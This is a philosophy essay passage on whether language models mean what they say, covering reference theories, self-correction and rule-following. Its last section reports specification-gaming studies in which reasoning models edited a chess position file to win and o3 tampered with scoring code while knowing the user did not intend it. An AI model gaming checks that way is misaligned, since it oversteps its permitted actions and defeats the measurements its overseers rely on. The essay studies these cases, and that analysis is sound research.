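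Kripke added that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has left the chain. Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, and therefore no intentions. But the intention serves to keep new uses in line with old ones, and training does this too, because engineers build models to use words as the training text does. After that, Koch thinks, a name keeps its reference as long as nobody forms an intention to use it differently.

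Koch extends the argument to words for kinds, including social kinds such as "point guard", a position in basketball. "Referee" presumably qualifies too. Kripke suggested that people could introduce the word "gold" for the kind that *almost all* of some sample belongs to. If something similar holds for "referee", a few fans mislabelled as referees needn't change what the word refers to, and the network's label for the new fan is false.

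But training keeps a model's use of a word in line with the training text, including its errors. A speaker who intends to mean what others mean, rather than just to copy how they talk, has a reason to drop a common error once she discovers it. Shared names raise another difficulty. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, criticising a related theory, imagine a model that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score. If most of the training text containing the name traces back to a famous boxer, that theory might imply that the model is talking about the boxer.

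Grindrod treats whether a model has meaningful internal states as a separate question from whether its words mean anything, and doubts that it has such states. A model trained on an invented language whose words referred to nothing would still become good at predicting its text, so learning to predict text doesn't give a model a function that concerns the world. Other philosophers have suggested that later training could give it one, if people reward the model for true answers. Grindrod thinks it would be odd for such a small addition to make the difference. That isn't a strong objection, since a brief act can give something a new function, as appointing a referee does.

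Grindrod is more optimistic that language models use words meaningfully. Gareth Evans distinguished producers of a naming practice, who deal with the thing named and can add information about it, from consumers, who only draw on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Language models would be consumers of every name, so they would depend on people but still use the names meaningfully.

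Millikan's theory can also apply to words. Speakers keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for them and their hearers, and the word still has that function when it fails to perform it. Unlike the ant's trail, a language model's words have a history of use behind them. Grindrod argues that they belong to the same lineage as speakers' words, because the model's analysis of that history helps explain why it prints them.

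If Koch or Grindrod is right, a model can print a false sentence, but that alone doesn't make the model mistaken by a standard of its own. A misprinted railway timetable also contains a falsehood without having misjudged anything.

### Søgaard's map

Søgaard sorts the debate by two kinds of meaning. Inferential meaning is a matter of how pieces of text relate to one another, as "car" implies "vehicle", while referential meaning connects text to the world. Philosophers and computer scientists have defended five positions:

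- Language models have neither kind.
- They have inferential meaning only.
- They have both, because the way they organise words internally resembles the way the world is organised.
- They have both, because of their place in a chain of speakers, as Koch holds.
- They have inferential meaning, but only chatbots trained on human feedback can have referential meaning.

Søgaard suspects that people who say they hold the first position really hold the second, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye do seem to hold the first. They argue that even "and" means nothing when a model prints it, because an electrical circuit can have the same structure.

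Against the last position, Søgaard imagines a model so good at conversation that training on feedback changes none of its weights. The model before training and the chatbot after it would be identical, but only the chatbot's words would refer to anything, which Søgaard finds absurd. The objection would also count against selected functions, since the broadcaster's network and the shop's could have the same weights and different functions. But what a thing is for may depend on its history, just as a forged banknote is still a forgery even if it matches a genuine one in every detail.

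Theories based only on history have more trouble explaining another example. Two models learn from the same text to complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One has linked "door" to slamming, the other to Benny. Both are connected to the speakers in the same way, but we would naturally say that the first understands the sentence better. Søgaard therefore defends a sixth position, on which both the model's internal organisation and its outside connections contribute to meaning. This seems right for "referee" too. A network that has learned only about stripes may print a word that refers to referees, but it cannot discover that a fan in stripes isn't one.

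### Correcting oneself

The philosopher Alan Millar links meaning something by a word to a commitment to use it accordingly. Someone who thinks "arcane" means ancient is properly committed only if she is disposed to change her use when she finds out what the word means. This suggests looking for standards in how a network responds to its own errors.

Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed errors in answers that fourteen language models then had to continue as their own. The models often carried on from the error, although they could correct the same error when it came from a user. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. So the models had the ability to recognise the errors but usually didn't use it until prompted.

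None of those models had been trained in extended reasoning, a practice that became common in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its model R1-Zero for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format, without showing it worked examples of self-correction. During training, the model increasingly stopped partway through a problem, wrote something like "wait" and tried again. This is much closer to what the chess player does when she takes back her claim, because it happens before anyone objects.

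It is less clear whose standard the model applied. The reward came from the researchers' answer key, and rechecking may just be a habit that raises the score. The researchers could test this by putting some wrong answers in the key. A model that kept withdrawing those answers, rather than learning to prefer them for the reward, would have something closer to a standard of its own.

### Breaking a rule knowingly

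A learner can also know a rule and not act on it. One of Barman and colleagues' models often misapplied formulas it had found itself, which looks like a failure of execution. In other experiments, though, agents have set a rule aside when they could apparently have followed it.

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some of the reasoning models tampered with the game instead of playing it out, for example by editing the file that stored the position so that their opponent was losing. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 sometimes raised its score by interfering with the code that measured its performance. When METR asked o3 ten times whether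 this was what the user had intended, it answered no every time.

A rule can still apply to someone who breaks it on purpose. Spearing, which means stabbing an opponent with the stick, is illegal in ice hockey, but players sometimes do it deliberately. The rule still applies to them, and they are still playing hockey when the referee sends them off. A law applies even to citizens who have never accepted it. A ban on tampering could apply to an agent in the same way, because the people who run the agent impose the ban.

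The chess agents acted outside the game when they edited the file, whereas the hockey player broke a rule within it. Editing the file is more like rearranging the pieces while the opponent is out of the room. A person who does that usually knows that the win won't count, and may try to hide what she did. The edited file alone doesn't show whether the agents had any concept of a win that doesn't count.

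o3's answers are good evidence that it could tell what the user had intended from what it had done, at least when asked. But sorting actions into intended and unintended is all that Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss mean by correctness, and it gives nobody a reason to prefer one kind to the other. Whether a rule guides an agent is a question about what the agent would do if the rule were different. Researchers could allow the chess agents to edit the file in half the games and forbid it in the other half, with the same reward for winning. An agent guided by the rule would edit the file only where it was allowed to, even if it had no chance of winning the other games.
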